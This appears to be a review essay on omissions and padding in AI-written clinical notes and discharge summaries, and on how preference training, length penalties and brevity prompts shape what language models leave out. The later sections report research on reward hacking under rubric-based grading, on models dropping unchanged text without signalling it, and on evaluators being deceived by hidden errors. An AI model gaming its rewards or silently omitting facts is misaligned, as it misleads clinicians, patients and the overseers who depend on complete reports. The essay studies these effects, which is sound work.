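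In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 summarized doctors' notes from 100 emergency visits, and two residents compared each summary with the note. GPT-4 left out something relevant in 47% of summaries and hallucinated in 42%. The hallucination rate would probably be lower in ordinary use, because in 15 of the 48 hallucinations that the researchers categorized, the model had filled in a blank left by the removal of identifying details.

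The study also included an older model, GPT-3.5, whose summaries had a median length of about 370 words, compared with 235 for GPT-4. Yet 50% of the GPT-3.5 summaries had omissions, so the extra length did not make them more complete.

A Stanford team tested a newer system on real discharges. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) summarizes the study, which JAMA Network Open published in May 2026. Every night for ten weeks, software built on Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a hospital course for each patient on one unit and emailed it to the doctors. The software refined each draft, checked it for hallucinations, and linked each statement to the note it came from. The pilot covered 384 discharges, and doctors used some of the AI's text in 57% of them.

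The doctors gave detailed feedback on 100 summaries, reporting omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in only 2. The hallucination check may have helped keep hallucinations low. Some of the missing facts concerned events after the overnight draft, or laboratory and pathology results stored outside the notes, so the model could not have included them by selecting better. In other cases, the model had the detail but did not identify it as important.

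Doctors thought that 88 of the 100 summaries had no potential for harm even unedited, and that one was likely to cause moderate harm. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that two independent investigators then reviewed that one and decided it posed no risk, and quotes the researchers as saying that the omissions "were identifiable during physician review".

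There are two reasons to be cautious about this. First, doctors can only report the omissions they notice, so every omission in the data was bound to be identifiable. Second, doctors had used 88 of the 100 summaries they gave feedback on. They commented on only 12 of the 165 they had not used, and the unused summaries may well have had the worst gaps.

### Which facts go missing

Information about allergies and drugs is an obvious weak point. It was the largest group in Fox and colleagues' census, with 111 findings from 33 consultations, although some of these were inventions rather than omissions. In one consultation, the clinician asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note recorded a prescription and omitted allergies. In another, the doctor told the patient to take up to two 500mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note listed "500mg up to four times daily",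 half the maximum dose the doctor gave.

Anderson and colleagues found errors about medication in all five scribes' notes. Two scribes left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy. Many of the medication errors seemed to start in the speech recognition, which handled drug names poorly. About a fifth of the transcription errors that could have affected a note ended up in it.

AI-written notes can also leave out the doctor's thinking. In 22 consultations, one of the scribes Fox and colleagues studied left out a diagnosis that the clinician had said aloud. One clinician told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note recorded the resulting advice without the diagnosis. Only that scribe made these errors, and it made them in both of its note formats, so its vendor might be able to fix the problem by changing the design. But Anderson and colleagues also saw notes that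 didn't combine the findings into an assessment even when the clinician had explained the reasoning.

Some of the Stanford summaries did not fully convey that the doctors were unsure of a diagnosis or were considering others, according to the researchers' account in TechTarget. This kind of omission is easy to miss because the remaining sentence can look fine. If the doctors thought a patient probably had pneumonia but hadn't ruled out a clot, a summary that mentions only pneumonia gives the GP no reason to think of a clot when the patient is still breathless a week later.

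The Stanford summaries also left out discharge plans for stable chronic conditions. These are easy to leave out because a summary of a hospital stay is mostly about what changed. But if the summary doesn't mention a patient's diabetes, her GP can't tell whether the hospital left her treatment alone or changed it and forgot to say so. A third group of complaints was about details that the summaries mentioned but didn't emphasize enough. On Lin and colleagues' scale, those details would have some coverage, so they wouldn't count as omissions.

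GPT-4's emergency summaries most often left out findings from the physical examination, such as a cut or a heart murmur, and 20% of the summaries omitted at least one. Williams and colleagues had a physician rate the potential harm of every error from 0 to 7, and most scores were low. Two omissions scored 4, meaning potential for permanent harm. In one, GPT-4 left out that staff had activated the hospital's emergency stroke response, and in the other it left out a patient's eye pressure measurement.

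An AI scribe's record can lack an examination finding because nobody said it aloud. *Ambient scribe in general practice* describes GPs who had to add findings by hand for this reason. Strictly speaking, the scribe didn't omit these findings, since they were never in its source, but the next reader won't have them unless someone adds them. Letting the scribe see as well as hear can help. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe that did both left out only 10 of 2,160 pieces of information from simulated medication histories. It got another 36 wrong, including one patient's prawn allergy, which it recorded as no known allergies.

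AI scribes also leave out practical advice. In eight of Fox and colleagues' consultations, they dropped parts of the plan about time off work or sick notes. One omission reported by physicians in Taylor and colleagues' study was a discussion of safety at home and a recommendation for assisted living. A cardiologist may not need that information, but a relative or social worker arranging the patient's care probably does.

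### Do clinicians leave out less?

The scribe audits don't show whether AI-written notes leave out more than clinicians' notes do, because they included no clinician-written notes for the same visits. A fair comparison would apply the same standard to both kinds of note. The studies that come closest to this mostly rely on ratings of completeness, and their results conflict.

In some comparisons with clinicians, the AI did better. NYU Langone's reviewers rated the AI's hospital course summaries as more complete than the physicians'. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of outpatient notes. The AI scribe's notes averaged 4.56 out of 5 for thoroughness, which included freedom from omissions, while the clinicians' averaged 3.94. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care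 records, raters preferred the AI's summary in 25 of 70 cases, partly because it had not left out important information. In one of those cases, the clinician's summary had a significant omission.

In the Dutch comparison of discharge summaries, by contrast, the AI's summaries scored lower for completeness, with a median of 4.5 out of 5 versus 5 for the physicians'. Some of that difference may have been intentional, because the vendor's prompt told the model to leave out routine or non-critical details. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* also reports that both reviewers would trust 95.5% of the physicians' summaries in routine care, but only 85.3% of the AI's. However, the physicians' summaries may have been better than usual, since only 300 of the 1,065 patients discharged that week had a finished letter that the researchers could consider.

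Similar average scores can also hide a difference in how often notes are badly incomplete. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* compared AI-written and physician-written notes for handing emergency patients over to hospital teams. The mean completeness scores were close, at 4.00 out of 5 for the AI and 4.16 for the physicians. But reviewers gave the AI's notes a 2 in 12 of 150 ratings, compared with 3 of 150 for the physicians' notes.

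*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared narratives for 100 hospital stays in San Francisco. The urgent care journal JUCM reports that the AI's narratives averaged 2.91 errors and the physicians' 1.82, counting errors of every kind. The average potential for harm per error was almost identical, at about 1.35 on a scale from 0 to 7. This does not make the two kinds of summary equally safe, because a summary with more errors gives the next doctor more chances to act on one.

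## Are AI-written records too long?

A note can leave out facts its readers need and still be too long. GPT-3.5's emergency summaries were much longer than GPT-4's and left out information about as often. A study of Dutch family doctors found both problems in everyday notes.

*Ambient scribe in general practice* covers 12 GPs' consultations, 264 without an AI scribe and 271 with one. A researcher counted the relevant clinical facts in the finished notes, which included any corrections the GPs had made. The study also counted the words under each SOAP heading.

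| Section | Words with the scribe | Facts of the matching kind |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | +15% | Details of the complaint +12%; background, such as family history, no clear change |
| Objective | No clear change | Examination findings and measurements −20% |
| Assessment | +19% | Diagnoses, no clear change |
| Plan | +57% | Prescriptions, referrals and other plans +18% |

The researcher counted each kind of fact wherever it appeared in the note, so the match between sections and facts is approximate. Still, the plan looks padded. It contained 18% more facts in 57% more words, so each fact took about a third more words than before. Meanwhile, the notes lost a fifth of their examination findings and measurements, such as pulse and temperature. (The study calls these "symptoms", a word that usually means what the patient reports.)

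The GPs dealt with about 1.25 complaints per consultation in both periods, and the results held when the researchers adjusted for the reason for the visit, so a change in the patients probably doesn't explain the difference. But only one person counted the facts, and every fact had equal weight, whether it was a normal pulse in a patient with a sore toe or a fast one in a patient with chest pain.

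### Why a longer note can contain less

AI scribes miss examination findings that nobody says aloud, but doctors say a lot about treatment. A GP may listen to a patient's chest in silence, then explain the treatment twice and add what to do if it fails. The note then has a long treatment plan but few examination findings.

Doctors also speak to patients less precisely than they write to colleagues. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a report on a trial at outpatient clinics on Australia's Gold Coast, a consultant said that doctors give patients only a general outline of a scan result, but that the patient's GP would want more precise terms.

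The Gold Coast researchers also printed part of one AI draft beside the clinician's final version. The patient was waiting for bowel surgery and had previously had *C. diff*, a bowel infection that antibiotics can trigger. The draft plan advised avoiding antibiotics unless absolutely necessary and recorded a discussion of risk factors. It didn't mention that the patient should keep taking amoxicillin, an antibiotic, every day until the operation, so the clinician added this. Perhaps nobody had mentioned amoxicillin during the consultation, but a later reader of the draft could reasonably have stopped the drug.

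Another possible cause, according to the Dutch researchers, is that GPs put less effort into the examination section when the scribe has already filled in the rest of the note. That would explain why the findings were still missing after the GPs had reviewed the notes, but the study didn't measure effort.

An AI-written note can be too long in one section and too short in another. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* (Wolfe and Welsh, 2026) describes interviews with 24 clinicians at the University of Iowa, who often found the AI's account of the patient's history too wordy and its assessment and plan too thin.

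### How much longer are the notes?

Most measurements from outpatient clinics show notes getting longer. In one study that Wolfe and Welsh review, after 46 clinicians started using DAX Copilot, Microsoft's AI scribe, they spent 20.4% less time in their notes, and the notes grew by 20.6%. In another, 167 physicians at UC Irvine spent about 14% less time on documentation and wrote modestly longer notes. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) summarizes a further quality improvement study that also found both effects.

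Documentation time can fall even as notes get longer, because an extra paragraph takes the doctor almost no effort when software does the typing. *For the record* cites several studies in which notes grew while clinicians typed a smaller share of the text.

Studies in emergency departments disagree on whether AI scribes make notes longer. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) analysed 10,344 visits to Stanford's emergency department, where doctors could choose whether to use DAX Copilot. They used it for 18.2% of visits, and the notes for those visits were 690 characters (about 115 words) shorter after adjustment for differences between patients and between doctors. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, reviewed more than 198,000 emergency visits at four sites and found that AI scribes produced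 longer notes. Doctors there used an AI scribe in only 4.3% of visits, or about 8,500.

The choice of product can't fully explain the difference, since DAX Copilot was associated with longer notes in the outpatient study and shorter ones at Stanford. Before adjustment, the mean Stanford note had 9,442 characters with the scribe and 11,087 without it, but the medians were much closer, at 8,628 and 8,874. Typical notes were therefore nearly the same length, and most of the gap in the means came from very long notes, which were less common with the scribe.

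The scribe may have shortened notes by replacing bulky templates, one explanation that Preiksaitis and colleagues suggest. Or doctors may have avoided using it for the patients who needed the longest notes. They did use it more for younger and less seriously ill patients, and statistical adjustment can't account for everything a doctor notices when deciding whether to use it. The researchers didn't assess the quality of the notes, so the lost words could have been clutter or clinical detail.

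Whether an AI scribe lengthens notes also depends on how long they were before it was introduced. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, the final versions of 248 notes had a median length of 203 words, about a seventh of the length of a typical Stanford note. The same scribe, writing the same way, could shorten notes in one department and lengthen them in another.

In that study, clinicians added a median of 50 words to each AI draft and deleted a median of zero. The drafts were short, so there may have been little to cut. But a clinician who spots a missing fact has a clear reason to add it, while leaving in a needless sentence does no obvious harm. If clinicians generally review drafts this way, their corrections will make notes more complete and longer.

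In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Scribes in the Emergency Department*, Morey, Jones and colleagues (2026) compared AI scribes with human scribes, not with doctors typing their own notes. Five early adopters at the Mayo Clinic took part. BestBETs' *AI-Assisted Documentation in Emergency Medicine* gives the results for 426 visits with AI and 284 with human scribes. The notes were of similar length, but doctors wrote more of the text themselves when they used AI. They also spent 4.3 minutes per adult patient in the notes section of the record, compared with 1.8 minutes when they used human scribes.

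Clinicians can type less without the note getting shorter. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, emergency clinicians typed 722 fewer characters per AI-assisted note, but the scribe added text of its own. The AI-assisted notes were also substantially less likely to contain copied text. That could matter more to readers than total length, because repeated text seems to have caused most of the growth in American notes before AI scribes arrived. A note of the same length with less repetition has more room for new information.

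### Thoroughness and succinctness, scored separately

A word count doesn't show whether the extra words were worth reading, so some researchers have asked clinicians to rate notes separately for thoroughness and succinctness, using versions of the PDQI-9 questionnaire. It scores each quality from 1 to 5 and defines a succinct note as brief, to the point and without redundancy. A long note without repetition could therefore score higher for succinctness than a short, repetitive one.

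*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of 97 outpatient visits in five specialties. For each visit, an AI scribe and a specialist who had not seen the patient each wrote a note from the same recording and transcript. Two clinicians then rated both notes without knowing which was which. Their scores show a clear trade-off, but those from the Gold Coast trial don't.

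| Study | Quality | Human notes | AI notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palm and colleagues | Thorough | 3.80 | 4.22 |
| Palm and colleagues | Succinct | 4.40 | 3.72 |
| Gold Coast trial | Thorough | 3.94 | 4.56 |
| Gold Coast trial | Succinct | 4.17 | 4.61 |

On the Gold Coast, the AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 overall and the clinicians' notes averaged 34.6. A third study favoured the human notes. EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes* describes this 2026 comparison of 11 AI scribes with 18 human note-takers on five standardised cases. Thirty raters scored ten aspects of quality without knowing who or what had written each note.

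I suspect differences in the human notes explain much of the disagreement. The Gold Coast clinicians wrote theirs during ordinary clinics, while the AI scribe listened in the background. In the other two studies, people wrote notes specifically for a comparison, and they probably took more care than a busy doctor would. That would explain why AI scribes compared better with routine notes than with notes written for research.

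The raters differed too. In the Gold Coast trial, one senior clinician from the project team scored all 18 pairs, and nothing in the trial's account indicates that the notes' sources were hidden. Palm and colleagues' raters didn't know the sources, but their study came from Suki, the company that makes the scribe.

Products also vary. Wolfe and Welsh report a trial in which 18 emergency physicians tried two AI scribes, whose notes scored 39 and 36.5 on a modified PDQI-9. That gap is as large as the one between AI and clinician notes in the Gold Coast study, although the two studies may have used different versions of the questionnaire.

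The raters in Palm and colleagues' study gave the AI notes slightly lower average scores than the human notes (4.20 versus 4.25) and more often found hallucinations in them (31% versus 20%). Yet they preferred the AI note overall 47% of the time and the human note 39%. Apparently they didn't mind the extra length much, or thought the extra detail was worth it.

The preferences varied by specialty. Both cardiology raters favoured the AI notes, and both raters in obstetrics and gynaecology favoured the human ones, one of them in 88% of cases. But one physician wrote all the human notes in each specialty, so the differences may reflect how those five physicians write as much as what specialists want.

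### What extra length costs a reader

Palm and colleagues' raters are a poor guide to how busy readers would react. They had the recording and the transcript, and their task was to judge the notes. A doctor with four minutes before the next appointment might be less tolerant of a thorough but wordy note, and would have no transcript to check for what the shorter note had left out.

The studies of note length timed the people who wrote the notes but not the people who read them later. They also didn't test whether readers missed facts or made worse decisions when the notes were longer. So these studies can't establish that AI-written notes are too long for their readers. The Dutch researchers ask whether the added length is useful or just note bloat, and call for research on how well the notes serve clinicians who provide follow-up care.

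So far, the case against long notes is mostly complaints, like those of the Californian doctors who wanted discharge summaries without obsolete ward plans. One doctor in the Gold Coast trial described getting a "whole spiel" from the scribe and being unable to remember whether it had all happened. The doctor said that checking it could take as long as writing the note. This work falls on the signer, who at least attended the consultation.

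Some readers gain from longer records. Another Gold Coast doctor used to write minimal letters for Australia's disability insurance scheme because they took so much extra time, but now provides comprehensive summaries. A patient whose support depends on such a letter may be better off with the longer version.

By a rough calculation, unnecessary words in a scribe's notes could take colleagues more time to read than the scribe saves. The Dutch GPs saved 42.7 seconds of documentation time per consultation. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* estimates reviewing time at a rate that works out to about 240 words a minute, or about 170 words in 42.7 seconds. If a scribe adds 170 unnecessary words, the first colleague to read the whole note spends as much extra time as the GP saved, and so does every reader after that. In practice readers skim, which takes less time but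 makes them more likely to miss something.

Some of this reading could be avoided without losing information. If the Dutch plans written with the scribe had used as few words per fact as the GPs' own plans, they would have been about a quarter shorter with the same number of facts.

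## How do preference training and pressure for short answers affect what is left out?

The length of an AI-written record depends partly on the vendor's instructions and partly on how a developer trained the underlying language model. Preference training at first made models wordier, and developers have since countered this by correcting the training and by penalising length directly. These pressures act on the number of words, so leaving out a drug allergy shortens the record about as much as leaving out a pleasantry.

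### How training came to favour longer answers

Preference training usually relies on a reward model, which the developer trains on people's choices between pairs of answers and which can then score any answer. If the reward model scores two answers to prompt *x* as *R*(*x*, *y*₁) and *R*(*x*, *y*₂), it predicts that people will prefer the first with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_1)}}{e^{R(x,y_1)} + e^{R(x,y_2)}}$$

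The developer then trains the main model towards high scores.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied how length affects preference training using three sets of preferences: human comparisons of answers to general questions, votes on technical answers at Stack Exchange, and machine-generated preferences about assistant conversations. In all three, the preferred answer was slightly more likely to be the longer one, and the reward models exaggerated that tendency. For general questions, the reward model matched the human choice only 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Training on those scores raised the average answer length from 100 tokens to 230.

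Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the improvement in reward was due to length by comparing answers within bands of 20 tokens. Only 2% of the improvement remained for general questions, compared with 27% for assistant conversations and 53% for technical answers. They also trained models with a reward based only on closeness to a target length. On general questions, those models beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, and models trained with the normal reward beat it in 58%. The judges were language models used in place of people, and they may also have favored longer answers. But picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of the time, so training for length must have changed more than the word count.

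Length also distorted the leaderboards that developers used to compare models. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges pairs of answers, a developer could raise a model's win rate by making its answers longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrected for this. *RainbowPO* (2024) explains that the method fits a regression to predict the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length, then leaves out the length term when calculating the win rate. The correction raised the leaderboard's correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, from 0.93 to 0.98.

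That correction is sensible for chat but would be riskier for records, where a summary that is longer because it includes the patient's allergies could lose some of the credit it deserves.

### Where length bias stands now

Length bias persists, but it no longer always favours long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics questions. Each question had a correct answer averaging 171 words, a padded correct answer averaging 477 and an incorrect answer averaging 184. An unbiased reward model would prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct answer was padded. An older reward model favoured the padding. Several newer ones penalised it, and could score a short incorrect answer above a padded correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference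 for length.

All five also tended to prefer a wrong answer stated flatly to the same answer prefaced with "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer was the hedged one, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. A doctor reading a clinical record may need to know that an earlier doctor was unsure of a diagnosis, and some of the Stanford discharge summaries failed to convey this. A bias against hedging is one possible cause, though nobody has tested that.

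LLM judges also vary in the length they prefer. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of the five models it tested favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones. But when one answer was a truncated version of the other, all five usually chose the complete one, with accuracies from 88% to 100%. A judge can therefore penalise padding and still reward completeness, at least when it can compare the complete and truncated versions.

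### Why developers want shorter answers

Language models produce text one token at a time, so a longer answer takes more time and computing power. Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, notes that many applications favour concise output to save tokens, reduce delays and cut costs. Users also complain about wordiness. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites research in which models used more words than necessary even when told to be concise.

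Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an effort setting that controls how long the model thinks. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because some users were facing very long waits (Anthropic, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*). Users then said the product felt less intelligent. They could raise the setting, but most stayed on the default until Anthropic reversed the change about a month later. A hospital's doctors might be just as unlikely to change the length setting on an AI scribe.

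Saving computation is a much stronger reason to shorten a model's reasoning than to shorten the records it writes. A reasoning model writes out long working before it answers, and one small model used about 4,000 tokens on a typical problem from a standard mathematics test, several times the length of most AI-written notes. Cutting a note from 500 words to 400 saves very little computation, so the better reason to cut it is to save the reader's time.

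### How a length penalty works

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, give a length penalty that reduces the reward for a correct answer according to how long it is compared with other correct answers to the same problem. For a problem *x* and an output *y*, the reward is

$$R(x,y) = \mathbf{1}\{y \text{ is correct}\}\left(1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{LEN}(y) - \mathrm{MEAN}(x)}{\mathrm{STD}(x)}\right)\right)$$

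The first factor is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. LEN is the number of tokens in the whole output, including the working. MEAN and STD are the average and standard deviation of the lengths of the model's correct answers to that problem. The function σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, and α, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets the strength of the penalty.

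With α at 0.2, a correct answer of average length earns 0.90. A correct answer one standard deviation shorter earns about 0.95, and one a standard deviation longer earns about 0.85. Correct answers of any length earn more than 0.80 and incorrect answers earn nothing, so a short wrong answer never earns more than a long correct one. Measuring length separately for each problem also allows long solutions to hard problems without a heavy penalty.

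With the penalty α set to 0.1, a seven-billion-parameter model's average output on the mathematics test fell from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and its accuracy fell by 1%. At 0.2, outputs were 77% shorter on easy school problems but only 22% shorter on competition problems than after the same training without a penalty. The strongest penalty, 0.4, reduced accuracy more.

The penalty can also be much stronger than α suggests. Many training methods rescale the rewards for a group of answers so that they always have the same spread. Suppose that every answer in a group is correct and that the rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. Their mean is 1 − α/2 and their standard deviation is α/√12, so after rescaling the shortest answer gets

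$$\frac{1 - (1 - \alpha/2)}{\alpha/\sqrt{12}} = \sqrt{3}$$

The α cancels out, so a tiny penalty has the same effect as a large one. When Arora and Zanette tried this rescaling, length and accuracy both dropped sharply, so they left the rescaling out.

Later work has tried to make penalties gentler. *Shorten After You're Right* (Yuan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) penalises only correct answers that are well over the shortest correct length, and only once accuracy is improving steadily. This method shortened mathematics responses by 33% and preserved performance. Shortening can even improve accuracy, which *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) found often peaked at an intermediate length. On one set of competition problems, a model averaging about 6,600 tokens got 24.7% right, while a version trained without a penalty averaged over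 12,000 and got 19.5%.

### From mathematics to records

Most of this research concerns mathematics, with some on logic and code, where software can check the result. Arora and Zanette removed problems without a numerical answer, such as proofs, from their training data. When the working is only a means to a number, a model can drop half of it and lose nothing as long as the number is right. But readers of a consultation note rely on the text itself, and no single number shows whether that text is right.

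Comparing an output only with others for the same source would carry over well to summaries. A summary of a six-week hospital stay should not lose marks for being longer than a summary of an overnight one. Deciding which summaries count as correct is harder. If the grader passes any draft that reads well and contains nothing false, every draft may pass. The rewards would then differ only by length, and the shortest draft would get the highest reward regardless of what it left out.

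Training a model with a length penalty on mathematics can also affect its other work. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on mathematics with a penalty of Arora and Zanette's form, then tested it on different tasks. One was to count the spelling mistakes in a long text that contained exactly one. The original model went through the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. The penalised model was right 84% of the time, and in half of its failures it had checked whole paragraphs at once. An AI scribe that skimmed a transcript in this way could miss a fact while reading and so leave it out of the note.

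Another task was to move one function out of a block of code and return the entire block. A more heavily penalised version of the model made the change but often stopped before copying out the rest, which needed no editing. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later part did need editing, the model's performance recovered completely. Its written reasoning gave no sign that it would leave anything out.

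Leaving out whatever hasn't changed is a small fault if the programmer still has the original file. It could be a serious one in a discharge summary, where the GP needs to know that the diabetes treatment stayed the same. Still, the model was small, and the researchers looked closely at only a few tasks. On 100 ordinary chat prompts, an LLM judge found no obvious increase in answers that gave too little information.

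Some penalties don't depend on correctness at all. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model on open-ended prompts and subtracted a fixed amount from the reward for every token:

$$\tilde{R}(x,y) = R_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n_{\mathrm{tok}}(y)}{100}$$

Here *R*<sub>RM</sub> is the reward model's score, *n*<sub>tok</sub> is the number of tokens and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Under this rule, a short wrong answer can score higher than a long correct one. As λ rose from 0 to 8, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, and accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the penalty caused neither change.

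Lamparth and colleagues argue that the length penalty pushed the training towards confident answers, since hedging takes words and reward models tend to give it lower scores. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only that test would have concluded that the shorter answers were just as good.

### Telling a model to be brief

A developer can also ask for brevity in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. Anthropic did this on 16 April 2026, when it released Claude Opus 4.7, a wordier model than its predecessor. It told Claude Code to keep text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer, and final responses to 100 words or fewer "unless the task requires more detail". (A tool call is a step in which the agent does something, such as running a program.)

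Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. After users complained about quality, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company withdrew the instruction on 20 April, four days after its release.

A 3% drop on one unnamed evaluation is modest evidence of harm, and Anthropic says the instruction hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. Two unrelated changes had also caused complaints that spring. For records, it matters more that weeks of testing missed the effect. The evaluations that eventually found it measured how well the model worked. Anthropic reports no measurement of what the shorter responses left out, even though an agent's final response may be the only account of its work that the user reads.

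The instruction also had an exception for final responses that needed more detail, but none for the text between tool calls. Even with the exception, the model has to judge how much detail the task requires, and a reader who gets 100 words can't tell whether it judged well.

A year earlier, the AI testing company Giskard had found that asking for brevity could make answers less accurate. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models questions, some with false premises. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. A misinformed answer named Italy and invented a secret agreement between the French and Italian leaders. When the system prompt asked for a short answer, 11 of the 17 models became significantly worse at resisting misinformation, with drops of up to 20%.

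Dora, writing for Giskard, suggests that a good rebuttal takes more words because the model has to point out the false premise, explain the mistake and give the right information, while a short answer may be long enough only to go along with the premise. His claim that models consistently chose brevity over accuracy is too strong, since six of the 17 showed no significant effect. All 17 models are now old.

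The experiment didn't involve summaries, but a record could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a patient says she is allergic to penicillin, and the doctor establishes that it once gave her an upset stomach. Writing only "penicillin allergy" is shorter, but leaving out the doctor's correction makes the record false, much as dropping "null" did with the demyelination result.

### Can raters see what is missing?

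A simple argument suggests that preference training might cause omissions. A rater who reads a consultation note without the transcript can see every unnecessary sentence, and each one takes time to read, but she can't tell that the note omits the patient's breathlessness. She therefore rates a short note with a gap at least as highly as a longer, complete one, and training on her ratings rewards the model for cutting.

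The argument assumes that the rater doesn't use the source. When people compare summaries, the source document is usually part of the prompt, so they could check it, but that takes time. *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* (Song, Yun and colleagues, 2024) cites a project in which detailed human feedback on 2,025 summaries cost over $30,000, or about $15 each, while a general impression is far cheaper to collect.

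The history of preference training suggests that raters often like extra words. A rater who can't check whether a note is complete may take length as a sign that it is, and her ratings will then push notes to become longer. Those notes could still have gaps, as GPT-3.5's long emergency summaries did. Raters who miss omissions therefore don't by themselves make notes short, but their ratings do little to train the model to keep the right facts. If a length penalty or a vendor's instruction then calls for fewer words, the model can earn as much reward for dropping a fact as for dropping a repetition.

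Another objection is that raters usually compare two answers. If one note mentions the breathlessness and the other doesn't, the rater can see the difference without opening the transcript. Comparison could catch many omissions, since most facts that one scribe missed in Anderson and colleagues' test appeared in another scribe's note. But two drafts from the same model probably share more gaps than notes from different products do. A rater who spots the extra fact also may not know whether it is important, incidental or invented.

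*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyzes the general problem mathematically. In one of its examples, a person sees an empty log and has to guess whether the software hid an error.

The problem would be smaller if the raters had witnessed what the documents describe. The emergency clinicians who corrected AI drafts mostly added words and seldom cut any, so a model trained on their corrections would probably learn to include more, and perhaps to be wordy, but it would still leave out whatever the clinicians had forgotten.

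Eventual readers would give different feedback again. A GP can tell when a discharge summary doesn't explain a medication change, because she expects an explanation, but she has no reason to suspect that a remark about breathlessness was left out. She may learn of it months later if the patient becomes ill. By then she is unlikely to connect it with the summary or report it to the developer. Readers' ratings could therefore improve the standard parts of a record and do little to keep unexpected facts in it. They would at least reflect how long a document takes to read, which a paid rater with nothing else to do may undervalue.

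### Training with graders that check the source

Song and colleagues came closest to testing what happens when the grader does use the source. They collected summaries of news, medical papers, meetings and other texts, and had language models grade them against the originals. In the most detailed form of grading, the model checked the summary for each key fact in the source and checked each sentence for errors. The researchers then trained Llama models to prefer the higher-scoring summaries.

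| Model and feedback | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before training | 0.864 | 0.583 | 0.450 |
| Llama 3 8B, one overall score | 0.878 | 0.595 | 0.514 |
| Llama 3 8B, detailed checks | 0.931 | 0.614 | 0.659 |
| Llama 3 70B, before training | 0.931 | 0.596 | 0.487 |
| Llama 3 70B, detailed checks | 0.950 | 0.632 | 0.754 |

Completeness is the share of key facts that the summary includes, and conciseness is the share of its sentences that convey key facts. The overall score in the second row came from the larger Llama model.

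These results suggest that preference training doesn't have to trade completeness for brevity. Summaries became more concise and slightly more complete, and detailed checks worked better than an overall score. But conciseness improved far more than completeness, and even the best model left out over a third of the key facts. Automated graders also produced the final scores, so some of the improvement may reflect what such graders tend to score highly.

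Checking for listed facts can cause the opposite problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions, with rewards based on a written list of criteria for each question. Most criteria were presence-based, which *Eat Your Precision* (2026) defines as checking whether a response contains something. Absence-based criteria check whether it avoids something. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight in the lists that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed.

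The trained medical model learned to include more. On a seven-point scale, judges who didn't use the list rated it 1.07 points higher than the original model for completeness, but 2.91 lower for conciseness and 0.85 lower for factual correctness. Judges with the list preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, while judges without it preferred the original on 78.4%. A hospital that rewarded its scribe only for covering a checklist might similarly get notes with fewer gaps but more text to search through.

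The graders also gave credit for facts that the answers didn't state. Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 cases in which the training grader accepted a criterion that three stronger models all rejected. In 34.6% of them, the grader had treated unstated information as if it were in the answer. In another 36.0%, the answer met only part of a criterion with several parts. A summary that named a drug but left out the reason for stopping it could pass such a check, and training would then reward the omission. A stronger grader made far fewer of these mistakes but still made some.

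Shortening the answers afterwards may not fix the problem. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested a variant of a model trained on such criteria and found that its answers were 42% shorter but no more appropriate. The paper concludes that length is "the vehicle, not the cause", because the reward had trained the model to collect points and it still did so in fewer words.

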